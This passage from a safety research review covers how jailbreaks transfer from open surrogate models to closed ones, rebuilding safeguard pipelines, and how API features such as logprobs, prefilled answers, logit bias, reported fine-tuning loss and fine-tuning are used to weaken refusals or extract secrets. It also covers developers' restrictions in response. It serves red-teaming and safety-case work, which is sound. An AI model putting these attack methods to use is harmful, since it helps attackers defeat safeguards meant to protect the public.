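the share of all the links that both models have in common. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score is poor evidence of safety.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for a cause inside the models. They used gradient search to produce 10,000 strings for each of four small open models. For each model they also computed a refusal direction **v**, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. If **a** is the model's activity on a request alone, and **a**′ its activity once the attacker has added a string, the string's push is

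push = **a** · **v** − **a**′ · **v**.

Strings transferred better when they made the model represent the request as much less harmful. Requests with a weak initial link to refusal were also easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one made little difference.

An attack's success on the surrogate is not enough to predict whether it will transfer. In Angell and colleagues' tests, stronger jailbreaks were more likely to transfer, but *JailBound* suggests that attacks may transfer less well when a search has tuned them very closely to one model. Its highest-value prompts reached 25.5 per cent on GPT-5.1, while prompts chosen for their effect on safety-sensitive behaviour reached 40.3 per cent. The first group probably exploited quirks of the surrogate.

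Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that strings optimised on Llama 3.2, the better-defended model, worked more often on Qwen than strings optimised on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. Cai and colleagues use the same tendency for defence. A jailbreak written for a large model will often defeat very small models as well, so their safeguard first runs a prompt through several small models and checks their draft answers for harm. It reduced missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4 per cent compared with a guard that reads only the prompt.

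### Surrogates related to the target

If jailbreaks transfer better between similar models, an attacker can try to make an open model more similar to the target. Angell and colleagues did this by distillation, training an open "student" model on an open "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added the student's own refusals to the training data so that it would not lose its safety training. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

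The training data contained none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests, so an attacker could collect the same kind of data from a commercial model without triggering a misuse classifier, although the provider might notice the volume of requests. The experiment shows that an attacker can copy weaknesses in a model's training. Because it used only open models without separate classifiers, it doesn't show whether the attacks would get past an external safeguard.

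Some developers of closed models also release open ones. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, a 2026 study of models that read images, used Qwen2-VL-7B as the surrogate for the closed Qwen-VL-Max and GLM-4V-9B for the closed GLM-4V-Plus. Its chosen pairings worked better than random ones, but one of them matched GPT-4o with an open model from other developers, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of sharing a developer. An attacker has an even closer surrogate when a company fine-tunes its product from a published base model. In *One Leak Away* (2025), the internal activity of the base Llama 2 model predicted with about 75 per cent accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on an unseen fine-tuned version.

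OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, let researchers test whether attacks built on open models work against a leading closed one. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) searched for attacks on gpt-oss-120b using 50 harmful requests, with up to 100 attempts at each. One model wrote the attacks and others graded the replies from 0 to 5. The search used no gradients, so the main benefit of having the weights was that nobody could watch or interrupt it.

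The 40 attacks described at the start, replayed word for word, worked 90 per cent of the time on GPT-4o mini, 70 per cent on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 did no worse than Google's model, even though OpenAI also made the surrogate, gpt-oss. Attacks may still transfer better between models from the same developer, because GPT-5 may be harder to attack in general than Gemini 3 Flash, which would hide the effect. A clean test would compare gpt-oss with an equally well-defended surrogate from another developer, using GPT-5 as the target for both.

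Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' tests between open models come closer to that comparison:

| Model on which the attacks were developed | Success on gpt-oss-20b | Success on gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 6% |
| The other gpt-oss model | 72% | 24% |

The other gpt-oss model was at least four times as useful as either unrelated surrogate. Some of that advantage may come from how hard the gpt-oss models are to attack, since attacks that defeat a well-defended model tend to transfer better to other models.

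The 70 per cent figure for GPT-5 also needs care in a safety case about novices, because it counts any reply graded 4 or 5. A grade of 4 means a competent person could act on the answer after modest extra research, while only a 5 describes a guide a novice could follow. On GPT-5, 17.5 per cent of the attacks scored 5. The grader was gpt-oss-120b itself, and Angell and colleagues found that weak graders substantially overstate transfer. Only ten of the original 50 requests concerned chemical or biological harm, where developers concentrate their classifiers.

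OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company investigated two extra questions before the release: whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to a High level of capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Neither question concerned attacks on OpenAI's closed models. There appears to be no published test of whether attacks transfer from Gemma, Google's open model family, to Gemini.

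### A home-made copy of the safeguards

When classifiers check a model's prompts and answers, an attacker needs more than a surrogate for the model alone. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could build a surrogate for the whole pipeline. Their target was an open model, Qwen3-14B, with one classifier checking prompts and another checking answers. Both classifiers were copies of Google's Gemma 2, given written instructions and examples of what to block. An existing attack that rephrases requests persuasively failed on every request in a set of unambiguously harmful ones.

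STACK develops an attack on each layer separately and then combines the attacks. In the first experiment, the attacker saw no scores but could tell which layer had blocked each attempt. STACK succeeded on 71 per cent of the requests, after a search that took 507 hours on H100 graphics processors. McKenzie and colleagues describe the attacker's access as realistic because Claude Opus 4's interface revealed which component had blocked a query, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5.

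In the second experiment, the attacker could not tell which layer of the target had blocked an attempt. The researchers built a proxy pipeline and had full access to it, including its scores. Its classifiers were based on Qwen3 instead of Gemma 2, with much simpler instructions and no examples. The search took 15 H100 hours, and the resulting attack succeeded on 33 per cent of requests against the real target. It sent the target at most 40 queries per request, one for each rephrasing.

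| | Direct search on the target | Transfer from the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker learned from the target during the search | Which layer blocked each attempt | In principle, nothing |
| Computing time | 507 H100 hours | 15 H100 hours |
| Success on the harmful requests | 71% | 33% |

The words "in principle" are needed because, to save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the best strings from the proxy by checking them against the target's individual classifiers, which a real attacker in this position could not do. That attacker would have to try combinations on the complete pipeline, which would take more queries and probably raise more flags. The transfer attack would also fail against a classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it, because such a classifier would process the harmful text before the string meant to evade it.

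In other respects the test favoured the defender. The researchers set the classifiers to refuse 15 per cent of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in most commercial products. But the classifiers had no specialised training, so the 33 per cent figure can't be used as an estimate of the success rate against Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems.

An attacker could make a closer copy by training it on the target's behaviour. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), Yao, Xia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They report a rule-matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in query fees. That rate measures how closely the copy follows the original's rules, not how often an attack on the copy would defeat the original. The attacker also loses some secrecy, because the training sets contained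 thousands of jailbreak and prompt-injection attempts, and the provider can audit such queries and refuse service to the account.

Developers sometimes publish a model that attackers can use as a stand-in for a closed one. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the open safety classifier that *Claudini*'s search methods defeated. Whether those attacks would also defeat OpenAI's production classifiers depends on how much the systems have in common. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their safeguards or closely related models, and to train safeguards on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

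### Fifty attempts at 2 per cent

A low transfer rate offers little protection if the attacker can try many different prompts. Suppose each candidate has a probability *p* of working on the target, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* candidates works is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The lowest success rate in Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' tests was 2 per cent, for attacks from Qwen3-8B on gpt-oss-120b. If each candidate attack independently has a 2 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 149 candidates, it passes 95 per cent. An attacker can produce those candidates on a surrogate model and send the target only 149 queries.

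In practice, outcomes are not independent. If the 50 candidates are ten minor variations on each of five ideas, and all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the attacker has only five separate chances. *P* then falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. If all 50 depend on the same weakness, *P* is only 2 per cent.

Ball and colleagues' data show this kind of bunching. Many strings worked on some requests and very few worked on others, so someone with a resistant request has a low chance of success at every attempt. Some strings worked on many requests, including ones they were not designed for.

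Repeated attempts on a single model show how inaccurate the formula can be. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' search got an answer graded 4 or 5 from gpt-oss-120b for 40 per cent of requests within ten attempts. If every attempt on every request had the same independent chance of success, the figure would have reached 92 per cent after 50 attempts and over 99 per cent after 100. It reached 74 and 90 per cent, even though the search could learn from earlier attempts. The easier requests succeeded early, so the remaining ones were harder.

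The calculation also depends on what *p* measures. STACK's 33 per cent already allows for 40 rephrasings of each request, so it is not the chance of success per query. If the candidates are universal jailbreaks, one success may be all the attacker needs, but an attacker whose jailbreak works on only one request still has the rest of the project to do.

### What the developer has to measure

When a red team finds an attack on a surrogate, the developer should first replay it unchanged on the deployed system. If it works, the search's need for weights is no reason to discount it. If it fails, the developer should replay it with the classifiers off to find out which layer stopped it. An attack that defeats the model and fails only at a classifier is much closer to success than one that fails at both.

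Even 50 failed replays of open-model attacks on a closed model are weak evidence that such attacks don't transfer. If 50 independent candidates all fail, the true transfer rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 50 fresh candidates would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5 per cent, the developer would need about 2,900 independent failures. Minor variations on the same idea don't count as independent tests, so the red team should use several search methods and surrogate models.

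The surrogates should be the best that the expected attackers could obtain. They should include a well-defended open model, any open model or classifier the developer has released, a model trained on the product's harmless answers, and a rebuilt version of the safeguard pipeline. A test that uses only Vicuna would miss most of the danger. The red team should also be able to adjust a failed attack using a limited number of queries to the target, because a real attacker can do that. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries would show how much of the attack the developer's monitoring could catch.

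For each successful attack, graders should judge whether the answer would help the attackers considered in the safety case, since a novice may be unable to use a reply that would help a trained chemist. The developer also needs to repeat the test when a stronger open model appears, including one of its own, because attacks that fail to transfer from today's surrogates may transfer from the new model.

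## What do log-probabilities and other API features give away?

An attacker can develop prompts on an open model, out of the developer's sight, but the developer's own service may also help the attacker. Businesses mostly reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive replies. APIs often have options that a chat window lacks. Depending on the provider and the year, a customer could ask for logprobs, make chosen words more or less likely, write the start of the model's answer, or train the model on their own examples. Providers added these options for ordinary customers, but researchers have used every one of them against the model or its owner.

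Some leaks reveal things the developer wants to keep secret, such as the model's size or a hidden prompt. Others help an attacker get past the model's refusal of harmful requests, and only those are directly relevant to a misuse safety case.

### Log-probabilities

Customers want logprobs as a measure of the model's confidence in its answers. The main example in OpenAI's programming guide *Using logprobs* (2023) is a program that sorts news headlines by topic. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model gave Art a probability of 97 per cent and Sports 1.4 per cent. A company can accept high-probability answers and send the rest to a person. The guide also uses logprobs to check whether a retrieved article contains enough to answer a question, and to decide when an autocomplete tool should suggest a word. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* lists much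 the same uses for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses.

Logprobs turn an attacker's query access into score access. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tried 50 harmful requests on a range of models and chose attacks to suit what each service offered. OpenAI's API had returned logprobs since December 2023, so for OpenAI's models they could add an automated search guided by logprobs to a handwritten prompt.

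| Model | Success with the written prompt alone | Success after a search guided by logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |

The GPT-4o row depends on a prompt written for that model. The standard prompt never worked on GPT-4o, and searching from that prompt helped very little. Logprobs were valuable only to an attacker who already had a fairly good prompt, which fits Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that logprobs help skilled attackers most.

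The table also overstates how much the logprobs contributed. It compares a fixed prompt with a search of up to 10,000 steps, and a long search without logprobs would also have had some success. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 graded the reply 10 out of 10, and Andriushchenko and colleagues concede that even such a reply may be of no use to an attacker.

OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens, but this limit did not hinder the search much. The API also returned slightly different values when the researchers repeated an identical query, which made the search less efficient but did not stop it.

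Anthropic did not offer logprobs, so the researchers took a prompt they had optimised on GPT-4 and tried it on six Claude models. It succeeded on 96 to 100 per cent of requests to four of them, and on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. The surrogate was a competitor's closed model, and OpenAI's logprobs had helped to break Anthropic's safeguards. A developer that withholds its own logprobs is therefore only partly protected while another developer's comparable model still returns them.

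### Prefilled answers

Anthropic's API had a different weakness. It let customers prefill an answer by writing the first words, which the model then continued. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* recommends prefilling to skip preambles, get output in a fixed format that other software can read, and keep a character consistent in role-play. Prefilling did not work with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

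Prefilling lets an attacker write the opening of the reply, where a model usually refuses, but it reveals nothing new about the model. The attacker can write a compliant opening directly instead of using logprobs to search for a prompt that makes one likely.

With prefilling, Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100 per cent success rate on every Claude model they tested, without any search. These models included Claude 3 Opus, on which the prompt from GPT-4 had failed every time. Claude 2.1 was the hardest to attack, needing up to 100 attempts per request, and the researchers warn that GPT-4 wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's replies as successes.

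This result is awkward for any scheme that ranks attackers by what they can see. Someone using prefill has only query access but can write the start of the model's answer, a power that otherwise comes with the weights, as it does for anyone running an open model. A safety case should list the settings that customers can change as well as the numbers they can read.

Anthropic has dropped prefill from its newer models, but Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and all the Gemini models they tested still accepted it in July 2026.

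### Logit bias and the model's last layer

Logit bias is an option that lets customers add a number they choose to the logits of particular tokens before the model picks its next token. A company might use it to keep certain words out of its chatbot's replies or to limit answers to a fixed list.

Logit bias alone gives a customer control but little information. It reveals much more when combined with logprobs. If an API reports logprobs for only the few most likely tokens, a customer can use logit bias to raise any other token into that group, read its logprob, and correct for the bias. Repeating this recovers the full set of logits, except for a constant added equally to all of them.

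Andriushchenko and colleagues mention two earlier jailbreak searches that relied on this combination and stopped working once OpenAI changed how the options interacted. The best-known use of the combination was to copy part of the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a complete set of logits reveals a model's width and most of the information in its last layer.

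A model's last layer is a table of weights, **W**, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and *h* columns. Everything before it turns a prompt *p* into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden state **g**(*p*). The last layer then turns the hidden state into logits:

**z** = **W** · **g**(*p*)

The number *h* is the model's width, which is much smaller than its vocabulary. The 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so each of its 32,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers.

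A toy model with three tokens and a width of two shows what logits can reveal. Its last layer always computes the third logit by adding the first two. One prompt gives the logits (2, 1, 3) and another gives (0, 4, 4). A third prompt gives (2, 5, 7), which is the sum of the first two responses, and every later response will also be a weighted sum of those two. Someone who saw only the logits could work out that the width is two and that the third logit is the sum of the others, which is a fact about the weights.

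For a real model, the attacker sends *n* different prompts, with *n* larger than *h*, and sets the responses side by side as the columns of a table **Q**. If **H** is the table of the corresponding hidden states, which the attacker cannot see, then

**Q** = **W** · **H**.

However many prompts the attacker sends, the columns of **Q** can point in at most *h* independent directions. A standard method, singular value decomposition, finds those directions by rewriting the table as

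**Q** = **U** · **Σ** · **V**ᵀ,

where **Σ** contains a singular value for each direction, measuring how strongly the responses vary along it. With perfect arithmetic, only *h* singular values would be above zero. Computers round their results, so the others come out tiny, and the attacker counts the large values before the sudden drop.

Carlini and colleagues showed this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Each new response added another direction up to 2,048 prompts, after which the number of large singular values stopped growing. Their automatic count gave 2,047, plus or minus one. On GPT-2 Small, with a nominal width of 768, the method gave 757, and the researchers found that the model does use only 757 dimensions.

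The same calculation recovers the last layer. If the attacker keeps only the *h* large directions and multiplies both sides by **V**, the result is

**U** · **Σ** = **Q** · **V** = **W** · (**H** · **V**) = **W** · **G**,

where **G** is an unknown table with *h* rows and *h* columns. The attacker therefore has **W** up to a linear transformation. The logits alone cannot settle what **G** is, because a model with last layer **W** · **G** and hidden states **G**⁻¹ · **g**(*p*) would produce exactly the same logits. To check the accuracy of the copy, the researchers found the **G** that fitted best and compared the result with Pythia's real weights. The typical error was 0.00003, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised model.

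They then attacked commercial models, with OpenAI's permission. Extracting the entire last layer took fewer than 20 million queries and cost $4 for a small model called ada, and took fewer than 40 million queries and cost $12 for babbage. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they found, 1,024 and 2,048, were correct. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost about $200, and the researchers estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost $2,000. For the chat version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, the figures were $800 and $8,000. The researchers did not extract the last layer of either larger model, in order to protect the weights.

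This attack gave someone with only score access a small part of the model's weights, the last layer. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, that layer would be about 2 per cent of the weights, and nobody can run a model from its last layer alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers, and they wrote that knowing the last one appeared to have no immediate practical consequences. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had also found that the attack worked with logit bias and no logprobs, at roughly ten times the cost.

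### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

Companies that build products on someone else's model usually place their own instructions ahead of the customer's message. These hidden instructions, or system prompts, may contain trade secrets, private information or rules about what the product must refuse. They influence every word of the answer, so the logprobs contain some information about them.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a separate model to work backwards from logprobs to the hidden prompt. They relied on the same fact as Carlini and colleagues, that the logprobs from a model of width *h* contain only about *h* independent numbers at each step. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that an attacker would need about 4,600 logprobs per step instead of all 100,277. Needing fewer logprobs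 let them use many steps of the answer, where earlier work had used only the first. The extra steps help because some parts of a prompt affect the output only later on.

On prompts like those in its training data, the method recovered up to 51 per cent of prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 23 per cent for the best earlier method based on logprobs. Results varied greatly by prompt type and model. The next table compares the two chat models under the same settings.

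| Type of hidden prompt | Recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat | Recovered exactly from Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those used in training | 45% | 33% |
| Requests for computer code | 57% | 22% |
| Conversations from an Anthropic dataset | 10% | 5% |

The researchers suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training makes its prompts harder to recover. Both targets were small open models, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a commercial model. An attacker targeting a commercial model would also have to obtain thousands of logprobs for each step through whatever options the API still allowed.

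A leaked prompt is mainly a problem for the company that wrote it, but it matters to a misuse safety case if the prompt contains the safeguard, as it did for the prompted classifiers in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments. Someone who has read the classifier's instructions can build a much better copy to practise attacks on.

In August 2026 Panfilov and colleagues reported that they could recover the hidden reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return to customers in encrypted form. In one demonstration, the recovered reasoning contained harmful information that the visible answer left out. After the researchers disclosed the flaw to the companies, the same attacks stopped working.

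### The loss reported by a fine-tuning service

Customers use fine-tuning services to adapt a closed model to a particular task. OpenAI gives the examples of training a model to write better code in a particular programming language, summarise text in a set format, or write personalised content. The job-matching company Indeed used the service for the recommendations it sends to job seekers.

To tell customers whether training is going well, a service reports the loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the answer in each training example. For a prompt *x* and a wanted answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the usual loss is

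*L* = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁).

The loss on a target answer is the answer's total logprob with the sign reversed. If the answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 1 per cent, the loss is about 4.6. A service that hides logprobs but reports the loss still gives out scores.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that this worked on Google's Gemini. The researchers submitted training jobs that barely changed the model and used the reported losses to guide a search. The losses were noisy, and Google's service returned them in shuffled order, but the researchers could largely undo the shuffling.

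The attack used 40 prompt-injection examples, in which a document contains an instruction meant to hijack the model. They also repeated the search with random numbers in place of the losses, which separates how much the score helps from how much trying many variations helps.

| Attack | Success on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Success on Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original injected instruction | 27.5% | 42.5% |
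| Search guided by random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search guided by the reported loss | 65% | 82% |

Using the score added about 21 percentage points on each model, and trying many variations added nearly as much. This estimate is more careful than the one for GPT-4 Turbo, which didn't separate the effect of the search from that of the score. All the search results are somewhat inflated because they use the best attempt found for each example.

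The whole set of attacks cost less than $10, since Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time. But the attacks were slow, because each example needed 90 training jobs, which took about 16 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. Labunets and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in November 2024, and in April 2025 Google restricted the settings the attacks had relied on.

The finding is about prompt injection, which is a different problem from misuse, but it has some relevance to a misuse safety case. The loss measures how far the model is from giving any answer the customer specifies, so in principle it could have guided a search for a jailbreak. However, the attacker would have had to submit examples of harmful answers, which the provider could screen.

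### Training the refusals away

Tuning access also lets an attacker train the model to comply, which is a much more direct attack. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues did this in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) through the commercial services for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, several Gemini models and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted Claude 3 Haiku, screened customers' training data, while Google's Vertex AI did not. The researchers got past the screening by mixing a few harmful examples into many harmless ones. Their most effective method also trained the model to respond to a particular jailbreak, which they then used in their requests.

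A fine-tuning job cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. The best method brought nearly every model close to the maximum on a 0-to-1 scale that combines willingness to answer with the quality of the answer. The tuned models complied with requests for help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge did about as well as before tuning, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse.

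The price is very small compared with the $30,000 budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, but it doesn't include the work of finding data that the screening would accept. Amazon's system rejected the researchers' first choice of harmless text, so they had to find another, and a novice might not know what to try next.

Because Vertex AI had no screening, Murphy and colleagues could measure how much an attacker loses by diluting the harmful examples. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, training on harmful examples alone scored about 50 percentage points higher than training on the diluted mixture. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gap was only 10 to 20 points, so screening that merely forces attackers to dilute their data would protect that model much less.

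Murphy and colleagues argue that releasing any model that customers can fine-tune amounts to releasing its "evil twin", which is equally capable but has no safeguards. They want developers to show that the model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. Leading developers can no longer make this kind of argument, known as an inability argument, in biology.

The comparison is slightly overstated for a hosted model, because the provider can still run separate classifiers over the tuned version's answers and can delete that version. Those checks can fail too. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack by Halawi and colleagues that taught GPT-4 to communicate in a cipher. The attack defeated the screening of training data, the safety examples that the provider mixed in, the tests run on the finished model and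 the classifiers that read its answers.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Since July 2026, it has accepted new training jobs only from organisations that had recently used a tuned model, and from 6 January 2027 it will accept none from self-serve customers. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which is due on 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gives no reason in the notice.

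### Which leaks count against a misuse claim

| Feature | What it adds to ordinary query access | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | Score access | Both: hidden prompts, and refusal |
| Logit bias with logprobs | Score access to every token, and the last layer's weights | Both, but mainly the developer's secrets |
| Prefilled answers | Control over how the reply begins | Refusal |
| Reported training loss | Score access, through the tuning service | Prompt-injection defences, and possibly refusal |
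| Training on the customer's examples | Tuning access | Refusal |
| Encrypted reasoning, before the fixes | Text that the provider meant to hide | Both |

The fact that researchers copied a commercial model's last layer gives almost no reason to doubt a misuse safety case. Preventing such copying protects a developer's trade secret but doesn't make the model any safer to offer to the public. Prefilling, which needs no mathematics, weakened the models' refusals far more.

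Most of the attacks on refusal in this table target the model itself. Logprobs show how close the model is to complying, but they don't reveal a separate classifier's verdict. If a service has strong classifiers, defeating the model's own refusals may be easier than getting past the classifiers. In the UK AI Security Institute's attack on Claude and GPT-5, a simple human-written jailbreak was enough to overcome the models' refusals. An API feature that weakens refusal therefore matters most where the classifiers are weak or don't cover the subject, or where the attacker can also train the model to disguise its answers.

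Clymer and colleagues require red teamers to have at least an attacker's resources, which should include every option a customer can switch on. A red team working in a chat window, or using only prompts carried over from GPT-4, could have concluded that Claude 3 Opus was robust, even though prefilling defeated it on every request. The team should also test the options in combination and on each older model still on sale. If the developer adds an option after the exercise, it needs to rerun the relevant tests, because attackers now have something the red team lacked.

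## How have developers cut back API features, and did attacks become dearer?

Since 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have withdrawn or restricted several API options that researchers used in attacks. Some attacks stopped working as a result, and others now need more queries. But developers have mostly measured the effects on distillation, in which someone trains another model on the product's outputs. It is much less clear how much harder it has become to jailbreak the product itself.

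### The restrictions and the reasons given

In 2024 OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to defend against Carlini and colleagues' extraction attack. OpenAI also changed how logit bias and logprobs interact, which blocked two jailbreak searches but not the one by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Google limited fine-tuning settings in April 2025, after Labunets and colleagues reported their attack on Gemini.

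Logprobs themselves remained available after the 2024 changes. OpenAI still returned them for GPT-4o, and Google documents them for Gemini on Vertex AI. Anthropic did not offer them in 2024, and its *Claude Platform release notes* for February to early September 2026 don't mention adding them. A company's general documentation is a poor guide to what any one model offers, because options can differ between models on the same API.

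Anthropic removed more options in 2026. The table lists the most relevant changes and the reason Anthropic gave for each. Fable is Anthropic's most capable line of widely available models, and Mythos is a related line for invited participants in a cybersecurity programme.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 does not accept prefilled answers | None |
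| 16 March | Customers can choose to leave the model's reasoning out of replies | Speed |
| 16 April to 30 June | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject any change to the sampling settings | None |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reject prefilled answers and requests to switch off reasoning | None |
| 24 July | Opus 5 lets customers switch off reasoning only at the "high" effort setting or below | None |
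| 31 August | New accounts can no longer edit a conversation around Claude's hidden reasoning on some models | Security: to hinder distillation |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reject forced tool use | None |

Prefilling attacks had jailbroken every Claude model that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested, so removing the feature closed a known vulnerability. But Anthropic's release notes don't describe the change as a security measure. OpenAI gave no reason for closing its self-serve fine-tuning.

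A developer can count a missing feature in its safety case no matter why it removed the feature. The reason matters more for C3, the claim that safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment. If a company dropped an option to simplify its product, a later team might restore it without realising that the safety case relied on its absence. A developer whose evidence depends on the absence of prefilling should therefore list that absence as a safeguard.

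When developers remove an option from new models, it remains available on older ones. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still accepted prefilled answers five months after Opus 4.6 came out without that option. Attackers lose the option entirely only when the developer retires the older models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June and Opus 4.1 in August.

### What an attacker loses

The sampling settings control how a model chooses among possible tokens. The best known is temperature, a number *T* that divides every logit before the service converts the logits into probabilities:

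*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

When the temperature *T* is close to zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so its answers are more repeatable. When *T* is 1, it picks each token with its original probability. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude the less likely tokens.

Fixing these settings makes answers harder to repeat, but an attacker can use the remaining randomness to estimate a hidden score. Suppose again that a rewording raises the chance of a compliant first word from 0.1 to 1 per cent. With logprobs, the attacker can see the improvement by querying each wording once. Without them, the attacker can send each wording 1,000 times and count the compliant replies, expecting about one from the original and ten from the rewording. In this example, hiding the logprobs means the comparison takes about 1,000 times as many queries.

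An attacker who can't see scores needs fewer tries to compare two wordings as the attack improves. If a rewording raises the chance of success from 20 to 60 per cent, 20 tries of each wording will usually show the difference, with about four successes against twelve. Hiding scores therefore adds the most queries at the start of a search, and an attacker who begins with a good handwritten prompt avoids many of them. The calculation assumes the provider lets the attacker keep sending the same harmful prompt.

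A model can call tools, such as a search engine or a company's booking system, and forced tool use let a customer require a tool call instead of a text reply. Like prefilling, it constrained how a reply began. Without it, the model can always decline in ordinary words. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells customers who need output in a fixed format to use other features instead.

Opus 5.5 also always reasons before it answers. Customers who used to switch reasoning off can now only choose a lower effort setting.

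### Preserved thinking

Anthropic gives a security reason for one of its 2026 restrictions, preserved thinking. The help page Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers edit earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. The defence works as follows:

1. Claude reasons before it answers. The API encrypts the reasoning and returns it as a "thinking block", which the customer's software can store but not read.
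2. At the next turn, the software sends back the conversation so far, including the system prompt, the available tools, the earlier messages and the thinking blocks. Claude needs all of this to continue where it stopped.
3. The API checks that everything before each thinking block is the same as when Claude produced it.
4. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. The customer can choose to have it drop the affected blocks instead, and Claude then answers without seeing that reasoning.

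Before this check existed, an attacker could keep a genuine thinking block and change the messages that came before it. Claude could still read the block, and the altered conversation could lead it to print the contents, so the attacker didn't have to break the encryption. OpenAI found the same weakness in its own products. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July 2026, manipulated conversations so that OpenAI's models reproduced their protected reasoning.

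Anthropic also limits which models can read a block. For example, Opus 5.5 cannot read reasoning from Fable or Mythos models, so an attacker can't give it a block from one of those models and ask it to reveal the reasoning. On four recent models, only the account that created a block or a linked account can use it. Anthropic says this protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after a ban.

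So far, the check on earlier messages covers all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, including those on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse from them. Someone with an older account can still edit conversations on those four models, although other defences may catch the attempt.

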